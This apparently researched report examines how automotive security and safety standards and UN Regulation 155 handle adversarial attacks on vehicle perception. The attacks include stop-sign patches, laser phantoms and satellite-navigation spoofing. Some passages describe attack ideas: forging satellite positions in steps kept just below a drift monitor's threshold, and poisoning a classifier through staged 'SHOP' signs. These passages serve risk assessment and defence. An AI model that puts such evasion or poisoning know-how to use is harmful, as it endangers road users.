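The impact of an attack depends on where it happens. A patch that makes the camera miss a stop sign is likely to kill someone if the sign is where a side road meets a fast main road, but not if it is at the exit of an empty car park. Engineers carry out the TARA while they are designing the car, so they don't know which sign an attacker will choose.

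Analysts usually rate the impact of a perception attack by assuming the worst location, which is reasonable because the attacker chooses where to attack. But almost every perception error is deadly in some location, so nearly all of them are rated severe and the ratings no longer help a company decide what to fix first. ISO 26262 partly avoids this problem by also considering how often a situation arises and whether the people involved can still prevent the harm. The risk value in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) combines only impact and attack feasibility.

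Breier and Hou cite industry work by Greiner and colleagues, who found that analysts also understand the window of opportunity very differently. They cite an earlier study of machine-learning models in automated driving too, in which Schröder and Breier concluded that a single value cannot express the attacker's effort.

### Treating the risk

The company can avoid a risk, reduce it, share it or retain it. To avoid the risk from the patch, it could stop the car from driving itself through junctions that are missing from its map. It could share the risk through contracts or insurance, which may pay for the damage but don't prevent the crash. If the company retains the risk, it records its reasons.

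ISO/SAE 21434 sets no risk value at which a company must act in a particular way. Costantino and colleagues count this among the standard's limits, because two companies can find the same risk in the same kind of product and treat it differently. A risk value of 5 for the patch therefore doesn't by itself require the company to build a more robust camera.

Most of the useful ways to reduce the risk, such as retraining the classifier, adding a second sensor or monitoring the driver, come from outside conventional security. ISO/SAE 21434 defines a cybersecurity control as a "measure that is modifying risk", which is broad enough to include them. It is harder to decide how much each one should lower the assessed risk.

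- **Retraining** might force the attacker to spend six months instead of one on a new pattern. That would raise the total to 23 and lower the risk from 5 to 3 in the matrix. But the attacker can study the retrained model and publish a new design, after which followers are back to a week or less. The five factors also have no place for the success rate, so a classifier that misses the patched sign in 20% of frames could get the same rating as one that misses it in 80%.
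- **Sensor fusion** helps if the attacker then has to deceive two sensors at once, which takes more expertise and equipment. A lidar can confirm that there is a flat object on a pole, but it can't normally read the sign, so it does little against the patch. A map that shows the stop sign would be more useful.
- **Driver monitoring** leaves the attack just as easy. It makes the crash less likely by keeping a Level 2 driver attentive, but the crash is still severe if the driver reacts too late, so the improvement may not appear in either rating.

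Breier and Hou would give a hardware countermeasure no credit until someone has evaluated it, even if its design has been described. The same rule would suit a retrained classifier. If a supplier writes only "adversarial training" in the treatment column, the carmaker still doesn't know how much harder the attack has become.

### Published assessments of perception attacks

The most detailed published ratings cover cameras. In *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) rated 38 attacks from the research literature. They used the attack-potential method but left out elapsed time, which they thought poorly suited to attacks that exploit hardware characteristics. They based the window of opportunity on the distance at which the original researchers tested each attack, and they rated attacks with a controllable result higher in impact.

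Thirteen attacks were rated low risk (1 or 2), 12 medium (3) and 13 high (4 or 5). The high-risk attacks on the physical scene needed no inside knowledge of the car. They included projecting images onto the road scene, aiming a laser at traffic lights and blinding the camera.

Kühr and colleagues rated several attacks with stickers or printed images as low risk, whereas the patch received a 5, largely because the ratings assume different levels of knowledge about the model. They gave 11 points for knowledge to any attack whose inventors had assumed full access to the model, while the rating of 5 assumes that a patch designed on a public model will transfer. Their scores describe the experiments as researchers carried them out, and a real attacker may find an easier way. The scores also omit elapsed time, which has the opposite effect of making slow attacks look easier than they are.

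In a broader 2026 study, Pavlitska and colleagues ran a safety analysis based on ISO 26262 alongside a TARA for camera perception at Levels 3 and 4. They applied both to five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness.

They rated all three threats that they linked to lack of robustness as high risk. They rated a crafted object in the scene and a sticker on a vehicle as moderately feasible, because the attacker has to get close, and poisoned training data as highly feasible. They proposed treatments including adversarial training (training the network on attack examples) and monitoring the integrity of the dataset. They rated delayed perception outputs as a low risk that a company could accept and monitor.

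The researchers acknowledge that the ratings were their own judgement. They used a scale of low, medium and high and did not score the five attack-potential factors. The study is useful for showing how to describe perception attacks in a TARA and for setting safety and security results side by side, but it offers much weaker evidence about how large the risks are.

Pavlitska and colleagues also cite two earlier studies. Ghosh and colleagues applied a TARA to vehicle perception in 2023, with adversarial attacks on traffic signs as one scenario. Grosse and Alahi compared the exposure and severity of attacks across the driving software in 2024, but did not complete a full TARA.

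### Assurance levels and ISO/SAE PAS 8475

A companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, is meant to help companies act on these ratings. DIN lists a draft dated July 2026, and Breier and Hou described the document as under publication in October.

A cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) sets how thoroughly a company must do its security work. Analysts determine it from the impact and the attack vector (Wooderson, 2025, *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*). In one example from the draft of ISO PAS 8475, the level determines what a cybersecurity assessment contains and how independent the review of the decision to carry it out must be. An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 describes four levels, but GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) reported that the draft reduced them to three: basic, intermediate and advanced.

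Classifying the attack vector is a problem here too. The existing annex assigns a physical attack with severe impact only the second-lowest of the four levels. If analysts classify the patch as physical, engineers would apply less rigorous engineering to it than to a remote attack with the same impact, even though the patch has a risk value of 5.

Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) is more promising for perception. It is the highest attack feasibility allowed after the company adds its controls, so a carmaker can use it to tell a supplier how strong the protection should be. For the patched stop sign, a target of "low" would mean at least 20 points, or 10 more than the patch scores now. The supplier could claim the extra points by saying that an attacker would need more than a month to defeat its retrained classifier, and the carmaker would need tests to check this. HORIBA MIRA expected TAF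 to appear only in an informative annex, so companies would be free to ignore it.

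## What do standards for AI in vehicles and for safety cases ask about malicious inputs?

A carmaker that orders a more robust sign classifier needs an agreed way for the supplier to show that the classifier has become harder to defeat. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't provide one. Newer documents on AI in vehicles and on safety cases are more likely to. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

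Under ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement that a company must meet to claim it follows the document, and "should" marks a recommendation. Informative annexes and technical reports contain no requirements, and ISO's most explicit text on malicious inputs to AI is in a technical report.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and ordinary disturbances

The main document on AI in production cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers unsafe behaviour caused by wrong outputs from an AI component, by systematic errors and by random hardware errors. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI, mainly machine learning.

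ISO considers AI applications too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, to set detailed requirements for the product. Each company builds an assurance argument for its own project. It derives safety requirements for the AI system, analyses the training data, tests the model and re-examines the argument once the cars are on the road. The evidence consists of the documents this work produces, such as requirements, test results and the argument itself. ISO doesn't set a general limit on how often a classifier may miss a sign.

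The table of contents of ISO/PAS 8800 lists no separate clause for adversarial inputs or cybersecurity, and the introduction does not include ISO/SAE 21434 among its five related publications. The document builds on ISO 21448, which excludes cybersecurity threats, so the natural reading is that adversarial patches are the security team's responsibility. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) make the same division in *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"*, where they discuss stickers on signs as a security risk and present ISO/PAS 8800 as a safety standard.

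Guidance on robustness could still cover adversarial inputs. An annex in ISO's final draft describes robust learning, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data) and ways to handle inputs unlike the training data. A company may use these methods against adversarial patches, but the annex is informative, so it doesn't require them.

A worked example from the chip company Qualcomm suggests how engineers interpret robustness in practice. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to software that checks whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. Its robustness requirement is that accuracy should fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is up to 5 metres off, the camera images are blurred or noisy, or there is light to moderate rain or fog.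 A supplier can test for all of these disturbances, but none of them comes from an attacker.

Another of their requirements is that the car alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h if its estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres against the map within 30 seconds. A faulty receiver might well exceed that limit. But an attacker who knew the limit could forge satellite signals to shift the position by 2.9 metres every 30 seconds, putting it 29 metres off after five minutes. The drift limit would not detect this error, though the camera and radar might.

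ISO/PAS 8800 also depends on earlier work by other teams, because it does not cover hazard and risk analysis. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that engineers need system-level requirements before they can begin the AI safety lifecycle. But according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, nobody has yet broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component in Level 3 systems.

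The gap is wider for the patched stop sign. A safety analysis under ISO 21448 excludes attacks, so a requirement to resist patches has to come from the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). If the security team never passes that requirement on, the AI team could follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and still never test the system against patches.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a paper on language models in cars, lists robustness testing among the methods that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests for value alignment, which means getting a system to act as people intend. The paper describes this testing as evaluation on a well-defined task and calls the standard's solutions incomplete for language models. This objection is weaker for a sign classifier, whose task is well defined. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, so a later edition could address attacks directly.

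### Methods in the general AI standards

ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies to safety-related AI in any industry. India has adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Unlike ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC TR 5469 has a clause headed "Resilience to adversarial and intentional malicious inputs", with a subclause on adversarial machine learning. As a technical report, it only offers guidance.

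The report advises engineers to check whether the test data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis, cover the reasonable variations of each, and are large and diverse enough. It also advises checking whether the model's results stay stable across inputs that a person would group together. This check is especially relevant to a patched stop sign, which a person still sees as a stop sign. The suggested techniques include generating adversarial examples, detecting them and training on them. To address poisoning, the report advises checking that nobody has maliciously altered the training or test data.

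Another suggestion is to measure robustness directly, for example with a "safe radius". For an input *x* and a model *M*, this is roughly the size of the smallest change that alters the model's answer:

*r*(*x*) = min ‖*x* − *x′*‖ subject to *M*(*x′*) ≠ *M*(*x*)

A larger radius means a more robust model, but the radius depends on how engineers measure changes to the image. For example, they might prove that the model's output stays the same when every pixel shifts by up to 3% of the brightness range. That proof doesn't cover a patch, which leaves most pixels unchanged but may change the rest by close to 100%.

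ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which ISO/PAS 8800 mentions as additional guidance, sorts robustness tests into statistical, formal and empirical. Statistical tests measure how often the model errs over many altered inputs, formal tests prove that no input within a defined set changes the answer, and empirical tests rely on trials, such as driving past printed patches. A formal proof would be the best evidence that a model can withstand an attacker, since it covers every input in the set. However, in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) don't expect formal proofs of safety for systems as complex as modern driving software. For now, a supplier would have to rely mostly on trials.

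TR 5469 also warns that training data added to deal with one risk can disrupt the measures against another, and that engineers can't test each measure separately. A supplier that retrains its classifier on patched signs therefore needs to repeat its tests on faded and dirty signs.

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should have more authority. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part of the specification as a set of requirements to be used alongside existing functional safety standards. The specification is not finished. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

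Security standards for AI are developing separately from vehicle standards. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024), a report from a European telecommunications standards body, includes adversarial attacks among its testing techniques. ISO/IEC 27090, on threats to AI systems, and a European standard on AI cybersecurity were both in the early stages as of August 2025, according to Wooderson and colleagues. Neither is specific to vehicles.

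### Security alongside safety in ISO/TS 5083

ISO/TS 5083:2025 covers a whole automated driving system (ADS) at Level 3 or 4, so it had to cover some security itself. In a presentation while it was still a draft, Simkin (2021) described it as guidance that starts from top-level safety goals, continues through design, verification and validation, and would outline cybersecurity considerations at every step.

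Under this approach, a team designing how the car stops at junctions would consider adversarial patches while choosing its sensors and deciding how far to trust the map. It is better to do this before the design is fixed, because afterwards the main options left are to retrain the classifier or restrict where the car may drive.

"Outlining considerations" is a weak obligation, though. A company could plausibly follow such guidance without producing a test result, by recording that it had considered patch attacks and explaining its design choice. For the classifier itself, ISO describes Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 as applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, so engineers who use that annex are working within a framework built around unintended errors.

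### Prompts and physical attacks in UL 4600

The American standard UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (third edition, 2023), sets out what a safety case must address for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. Level 2 cars are largely outside its scope because it doesn't cover how well a human driver supervises the system.

Each clause contains a requirement followed by "prompt elements", which are topics for the safety case to address. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* lists four ranks of prompt: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. A developer must address every mandatory prompt. It can omit a required prompt only if that prompt can't apply to the vehicle, and it can omit a highly recommended one if it records a good reason. Recommended prompts are optional. UL doesn't consider the lists exhaustive and expects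 design teams to add topics that matter for their vehicle.

The developer decides how to meet each goal. In a presentation reported in ULSE's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman gave the example of avoiding pedestrians. A developer might argue that the car steers around the pedestrians it detects, and stops if it can't steer around them. The hard part is then showing that the car detects them.

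UL includes foreseeable misuse, abuse and physical attacks, and gives physical damage to a sensor as an example. It leaves out the details of information security, apart from a general requirement for a security plan and some prompts on problems that may be unique to autonomous vehicles. The scope list that GlobalSpec reproduces includes "accidental and malicious physical acts" by pedestrians, other road users and people off the road, as well as the effects of incorrect or biased machine-learning training data.

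Sticking a patch on a sign is a malicious physical act, so a developer would find it hard to argue that it is outside the scope of UL 4600. ISO/PAS 8800 gives a weaker basis for covering it. The laser is a less clear case because it needn't damage the sensor. A developer might call the false echoes an information security matter and refer to the security plan. UL 4600 permits but does not require conformity with other safety and security standards, so that plan doesn't have to follow ISO/SAE 21434. Poisoned data would count as incorrect data whatever the poisoner's motive, but a developer looking only for accidental labelling mistakes could miss it.

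A developer can also accept that an attack is in scope and argue that it adds little risk. UL 4600 judges acceptability by the risk of the whole vehicle, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that adding up all the individual risks is a highly recommended prompt. If a company expected ten serious crashes per billion kilometres from all other causes and one from patches, it might reasonably work on the other causes first. But the figure for patches depends on how often people will attack cars. There is little data on that, and the rate could change suddenly if someone published a patch design.

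### The 2021 European recommendations

In 2021, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) recommended a more demanding measure, repeated security testing of the AI itself. Their report, by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, is titled *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*.

One of its scenarios resembles the stop-sign patch, and Dede and colleagues rated the impact as medium to high. They expected few knock-on effects, since the attack affects only cars that pass the sign, and thought authorities could restore the sign within hours of noticing. Their countermeasures included hardening the classifier, adding sensors and comparing camera readings with a digital map. They also attacked a sign-recognition model with altered images. A sticker-like change made it classify a "keep right" sign as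 "priority road", and another attack made it detect more than 100 signs in a scene that had two.

The report made five recommendations:

- test the security and robustness of AI models and data throughout their life, instead of once during development;
- set AI security policies for the whole supply chain, including companies that provide pre-trained models;
- build security into AI functions from the start;
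- prepare for incidents, with plans for handling vulnerabilities and distributing fixes;
- train more people in AI security and put vehicle, machine-learning and security experts on the same teams.

None of these was binding. Later standards cover some of the same ground, though not necessarily because of the report. ISO/PAS 8800 requires monitoring during operation and, as Abbaspour and colleagues explain, a new approval before a modified AI system returns to use. The third edition of UL 4600 added requirements on what happens to the safety case after an incident.

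There has been less progress on the first recommendation, security testing of the models. The monitoring in ISO/PAS 8800 concerns safety performance in general, and a company can do it without attacking its own classifier. Ullrich and colleagues found in 2024 that vehicle standards for AI safety lagged behind general AI standards in their treatment of data and the system's lifecycle.

### A safety case for the patched stop sign

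Suppose a company runs Level 4 taxis in a city it has mapped in detail. Its safety case claims that a taxi will stop at every stop sign in the area, even one with an adversarial patch on it. Three other claims support this one. The details below are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The map shows the stop signs, and the taxi stops at them even if the camera sees nothing | Survey of the city's signs; track runs with signs covered | New and temporary signs |
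| The classifier recognises patched signs | 300 different printed patches on a test track, with no misses | Patches designed later to beat this classifier |
| The company notices attacks and responds | Alerts when the map and camera disagree; rehearsed software updates | The first taxis to meet a new patch; signs missing from the map |

The map is the strongest support because an adversarial patch doesn't change it. The attacker would also have to tamper with the map, which is an ordinary computer intrusion and much easier to address with conventional security.

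The claim about the classifier is the weakest, although its evidence looks the most scientific. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 300 tests without a miss seem to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%.

That calculation assumes that future patches will be drawn at random from the same source as the 300, but an attacker keeps searching until a patch works and then uses that one. A patch that fools the classifier every time could exist even if none of the 300 fooled it. Training on the 300 patches doesn't rule out such a patch either. Dede and colleagues point out that adversarial training protects a model only against a limited set of attacks.

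The final draft of ISO/PAS 8800 offers a way to make this weakness explicit. Its example argument uses "assurance claim points", where the author adds reasons for trusting an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. Here the company should attach one to the inference from tested patches to future patches. The company could report how long a skilled team tried to defeat the classifier, how much the team knew about the model and whether the team could adapt after each failure. Deciding what result should count as a pass is a separate and difficult question.

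The weakness matters most at temporary stop signs, such as those at roadworks. These signs aren't on the map, so the taxi depends on the classifier alone, and the alert that compares the map with the camera can't check the classifier's output. The company could narrow its main claim to mapped signs, but the taxis would still encounter temporary ones. It would be safer for the taxis to stop or ask a remote operator for help whenever they detect roadworks, as long as the attacker can't hide the roadworks too.

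Some safety-case methods are stricter. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) builds on one called Assurance 2.0, which aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. A newly published patch is that kind of information, so the classifier claim could hardly meet this standard by itself.

### Whether companies grade themselves

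Critics of safety cases object that the company being judged writes the argument, chooses the evidence and decides how much risk is acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* observes that under UL 4600 a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case", which gives whoever writes the case considerable latitude. The taxi company could have tested only old patches, or declared attacks too rare to matter, and still produced a well-organized safety case. The criticism applies beyond voluntary standards, since UN rules on automated driving require a safety case and bills in the United States Congress would too.

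Defenders point out that UL 4600 requires an independent assessment as well as the company's own, which UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) renamed from "self-audit" to "self-assessment". The prompts help because an assessor can ask why the case doesn't mention malicious physical acts. But if the company chooses and pays the assessor, even a competent and honest one may find it hard to delay a launch.

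ISO/PAS 8800 also provides for periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument using data from the field, which can help expose a bad argument. This works well for a classifier that often misses faded signs, because the misses accumulate and engineers can inspect the signs. It works less well for attacks, because there may be no data until the first one, and the attacker may have removed the patch before anyone inspects the junction.

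An attacker can also corrupt a model through field data. In another scenario from Dede and colleagues, an attacker puts up boards that look like stop signs but read "SHOP". Cars stop for them and report an anomaly, and a human reviewer reasonably labels the boards as something to ignore. Once the model has been trained on enough of these corrections, the attacker uses a sticker to turn the T on a real stop sign into an H, and cars drive past without stopping.

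The reply is therefore more convincing for everyday hazards than for perception attacks. An assessor can confirm from the taxi company's file that it tested 300 patches without a miss. But to find out whether an attacker could make a patch that works, the assessor would have to commission people to try. UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 largely leave the company and its assessor to decide whether to do that.

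## Does UN Regulation 155 require protection against sensor spoofing?

Under UN Regulation 155, a government authority can refuse to approve a vehicle even if the company and its assessor are satisfied with it. The regulation explicitly covers forged satellite-navigation and vehicle-to-vehicle radio messages. For cameras, radar and lidar, it contains little beyond a general duty to consider "any other relevant risk", so whether it requires protection against spoofing these sensors depends largely on how an authority interprets that phrase.

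### Certifying the company, then approving the vehicle

In the first stage, *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, consolidated text, 2025) requires a manufacturer to show an approval authority that it has a working cybersecurity management system (CSMS). The CSMS must include processes for finding and treating risks, testing vehicles, watching for attacks and responding to them within a "reasonable timeframe". These processes must cover development, production and the period after production ends, for as long as vehicles of that type are in use. The authority then issues a certificate that lasts at most three years, which it can withdraw earlier if the manufacturer stops meeting the requirements.

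In the second stage, the manufacturer applies for approval of each vehicle type. It needs a valid CSMS certificate, an "exhaustive" risk assessment for that type, proportionate mitigations, and its own tests showing that the mitigations work. The authority or its technical service checks the documents, then tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the documented measures. These tests cover a sample of the measures and focus on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. The choice of feasibility method lets a team give the stop-sign patch a risk value of 2 instead of 5, and the lower value makes it less likely that anyone outside the company will test for the attack.

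The regulation applies to cars and buses (category M), vans and lorries (N), trailers (O), and motorcycles and other light vehicles (L), provided they have at least one electronic control unit. Supplement 3, in force since January 2025, extended it to all of category L, according to the rule-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* says that in the EU, new types of car, bus, van and lorry have needed approval since July 2022, and existing types since July 2024. The dates for small production runs were July 2024 and July 2026.

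According to VCA, the approval is based on an audit that includes interviews as well as documents, and only vehicle manufacturers can obtain it. A company that makes cameras or lidars cannot apply for it, so the carmaker has to show that it manages the risks from its suppliers.

### Is an altered road sign a cyber threat?

The regulation defines cybersecurity as the condition in which vehicles and their functions are "protected from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". The camera and the computer that runs the classifier are electronic components, so whether the definition covers a patch on a road sign depends on whether the patch counts as a cyber threat to them.

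A manufacturer could argue that Regulation 155 does not require protection against sensor spoofing, because nobody has broken into the car and nothing in it has failed. The regulation does not define "cyber threat", and the phrase ordinarily suggests networks and malicious software.

The regulation defines "threat" broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. The definition does not require intrusion. The regulation's definition of a vulnerability, like the one in ISO/SAE 21434, is broad enough to include the classifier's blind spot. Its definition of cybersecurity also covers protection of the vehicle's functions, which include stopping at junctions.

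The best evidence for the broad reading is an example in Annex 5, the regulation's list of threats and mitigations. In it, someone uses a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor that measures magnetic fields. The attacker alters no software, and the sensor correctly measures the field it is exposed to. If that is a cyber threat, sending false laser echoes into a lidar would seem to be one too.

The patch is a less certain case. The person with the magnet interferes with the vehicle, and the example appears under the heading of physical manipulation of systems, which the regulation defines as sets of components that carry out a function. A road sign is not part of such a system. The broad reading still seems better for the patch because the harm occurs through the car's electronics, but an authority could reasonably disagree.

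### What Annex 5 lists

Part A of the annex lists threats, Part B pairs them with mitigations in the vehicle, and Part C covers systems outside the vehicle, such as the manufacturer's servers. The regulation does not contain the words "camera", "radar" or "lidar".

The word "spoofing" appears in entry 4, which covers false "messages or data received by the vehicle". Entry 4.1 covers an attacker who impersonates a legitimate sender. Its examples are satellite-navigation messages and V2X messages, which vehicles exchange by radio with each other and with roadside equipment. Entry 4.2 covers a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many vehicles. The whole group of entries concerns communication channels, and a lidar echo is not a communication, although the examples in 4.1 end with "etc." and could be stretched to include it.

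The mitigation for 4.1, M10, is that the vehicle "shall verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives". For V2X, this usually means a digital signature. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key. A forger without the secret key cannot produce a valid code. The mitigation for the Sybil attack, M11, is secure storage of cryptographic keys.

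None of this applies to a stop sign, which has no cryptographic key. A lidar that randomises its pulses performs a rough authenticity check when it rejects echoes with the wrong timing, but a phantom created with a mirror would pass it. The patched sign would also pass a check of authenticity and integrity, because the light came from the sign and nobody altered the image. A car could therefore comply fully with M10 and still drive into the junction without stopping.

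The table matches the main perception attacks to the closest entries.

| Attack | Closest entry in Annex 5 | Paired mitigation | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged satellite-navigation messages | 4.1, spoofed messages | Verify authenticity and integrity | Named as an example |
| Laser or radio signals that create a phantom | 16.3, interference with sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Arguable threat, unhelpful mitigation |
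| Patch on a stop sign | 6.1, information from an untrusted source | Verify authenticity and integrity | Poor |
| Malware that changes lidar readings | 22.2, malicious software | Access control | Good |
| Poisoned training data | 27.1, software engineered to enable an attack | Good practice in development | Reasonable |

Entry 16.3, "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", is the one that might cover cameras, radar and lidar directly. If "short range wireless" describes the sensors as well as the systems, the entry might cover radar but not cameras. If it describes only the systems, the entry covers all three kinds of sensor. The parent entry is about connectivity, such as remote control and short-range radio links, which favours the narrower reading. The mitigation is security controls on systems with remote access, which makes sense for a wireless key but offers almost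 no guidance on protecting lidar.

Part B gives more useful advice in its entries on evading monitoring systems and falsifying data such as mileage and speed. It suggests comparing data from different sources to counter "data manipulation attacks on sensors", which is the same idea as checking the camera against the lidar or the map. But the text uses "could" where most mitigations use "shall", and an engineer working on stop-sign recognition has little reason to read the entries on mileage fraud.

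Part B also weakens the argument from the magnet example, because it restates that entry without the sensor examples and pairs it with measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access. Such measures can make a gearbox harder to reach, but a carmaker can't use them to control access to every stop sign.

### "Any other relevant risk"

Annex 5 is a minimum. The manufacturer must consider every threat in Part A "as well as any other relevant risk", and its CSMS must include a way to identify threats not listed there. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), a 2022 workshop of countries under both UN vehicle agreements concluded that the regulation had its main effect through the risk assessment and that Annex 5 should not become a checklist.

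This duty is the most convincing reason to think the regulation covers perception attacks. Researchers have published such attacks, some of which have worked on production systems or moving vehicles, and a resulting crash could kill someone. A company seeking approval for a driverless taxi would struggle to explain why the risk was irrelevant, though this would be much easier for a company selling a Level 2 car that reads signs only to display the speed limit.

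The duty is weaker, however, for threats that the regulation does not list. An authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment is not exhaustive, which explicitly includes cases where the manufacturer skipped a threat listed in Part A. Patches on signs are not listed there, so if the manufacturer skipped them, the authority must decide that they were relevant before it can refuse approval on that ground.

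The duty to protect the vehicle applies to risks "identified in the vehicle manufacturer's risk assessment". A manufacturer that lists the patch attack and rates it honestly therefore has to act on it, but one that omits the attack, by oversight or by choice, has no such duty unless the authority challenges the assessment. The requirement that the assessment be exhaustive is meant to prevent such omissions, but it only works if the assessor knows enough about perception to notice them. The regulation does require authorities to have staff with suitable cybersecurity skills and knowledge of vehicle risk assessment. A footnote gives ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and the 2019 specification on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as examples.

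Once the risk assessment includes the adversarial patch, the manufacturer has a fairly free choice of mitigation. If the mitigations in Annex 5 are irrelevant or insufficient for a risk, the manufacturer must use another appropriate one, such as a map that shows the stop signs or a retrained classifier. The mitigation must be "proportionate", but the regulation sets no numerical threshold for this.

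The manufacturer's duties continue after approval. If someone publishes an adversarial patch that fools a car already on sale, the manufacturer should detect this through its monitoring, and must respond if it finds, under its own process, that the threat needs a response. At least once a year, it must also report on its monitoring and confirm that its mitigations still work. The vehicle must support the detection of attacks and keep data for later investigation. This is difficult when an attack hides a stop sign, because a car that failed to detect the sign may have nothing unusual in its logs. The manufacturer would need to record extra data, such as each mismatch between the camera's detections and the map.

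### SAE's objection and Supplement 2

The dispute over entry 4.1 shows how much a single example in Annex 5 can matter. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International formally proposed in July 2022 to clarify the mitigation for spoofed messages. The proposal went to GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated and connected vehicles, which passed it to its informal group on cybersecurity.

SAE brought the matter back to GRVA in January 2023, and the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) summarises the argument. SAE's expert accepted that cryptographic authentication might be a good defence against forged satellite signals, but objected to the annex listing satellite navigation as an example before the technology was in wide production use, because this could restrict how companies designed their cars. The International Telecommunication Union's expert confirmed that the technology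 was not yet deployed. The American expert added that the annex did not mention alternatives and that other technology could perform equally well.

The British expert replied that the regulation did not mandate any technology. SAE's expert agreed, but said that an example could become a requirement in practice, as had already happened to a Tier 2 supplier, a company that sells to the carmaker's direct suppliers. GRVA put off the question until May.

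The British expert was right about the wording. M10 doesn't mention cryptography, and the manufacturer may use another mitigation where a listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. SAE's worry was still reasonable. The regulation also allows a substitute when a listed mitigation is technically infeasible. For cars, lorries and trailers, however, this applies only if the type was first approved before July 2024. A supplier working on a newer car can't rely on that clause, and its customer may find it easier to demand cryptographic signatures than to defend an alternative to the authority.

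Supplement 2, which amended the spoofing examples a few months later, came from the cybersecurity group and was not a response to SAE's proposal. GlobalAutoRegs shows that it made a much smaller change. The old text referred to "802.11p", an outdated name for one type of V2X radio, and to platooning, in which vehicles drive in a close convoy linked by radio. The group replaced these with the general term V2X and more common uses of it. GRVA adopted this change at the January meeting where it postponed SAE's proposal. WP.29 approved it in June 2023 by 35 votes to none, and it took effect on 5 January 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

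SAE submitted more wording on satellite navigation in April 2023, and UNECE (2023) invited GRVA in an agenda to review the cybersecurity group's conclusion on SAE's proposals. Whatever the group concluded, the 2025 text of the entry still gives satellite-navigation messages as an example and pairs them with M10.

The episode shows a risk in adding camera or lidar spoofing to Annex 5. If a new entry reused M10's authentication requirement, a supplier could be contractually required to authenticate light from a road sign. An entry that specified the result, such as a car still stopping when one sensor is spoofed, would avoid that problem, but someone would have to devise a test for it.

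### The United Kingdom's proposal on operator risks

The most recent attempt to extend Annex 5 concerns automated vehicles, but not their sensors. In September 2025 the United Kingdom identified two gaps in the regulation, one concerning software development and the other concerning vehicles that operate under a separate organisation's oversight (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2025). In April 2026 it developed the second into a proposal on "operator risks".

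Regulation 155 makes manufacturers manage risks from their suppliers, but the operator of a robotaxi fleet is a customer, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). Hackers who break into the operator's systems could send the vehicles unauthorised requests. The United Kingdom therefore wants manufacturers to identify these risks, tell operators about them and specify minimum security for the workstations that connect to the automated driving system (ADS). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the proposed changes to Annex 5 cover spoofed messages, code injection, denial of service and similar attacks on communications.

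Those entries would still not cover a patch or a laser. The proposal matters indirectly, because one sensible defence against perception attacks is to connect a taxi to a remote operator for help when its sensors give conflicting readings. The taxi then depends less on its classifier and more on the operator's network, so a hacked workstation could undo the benefit.

The proposal has progressed slowly. The cybersecurity group considered it in April 2026 and decided at its next session, which ended on 1 July, that it "requires further development", according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that on 3 September the group did not discuss the proposal but invited members to consider a general update of Annex 5. The group's document list in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which runs to 20 November, shows no revised version. A draft Supplement 4 is due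 for a vote in March 2027, but it covers the regulation's scope and which authority issues the certificates.

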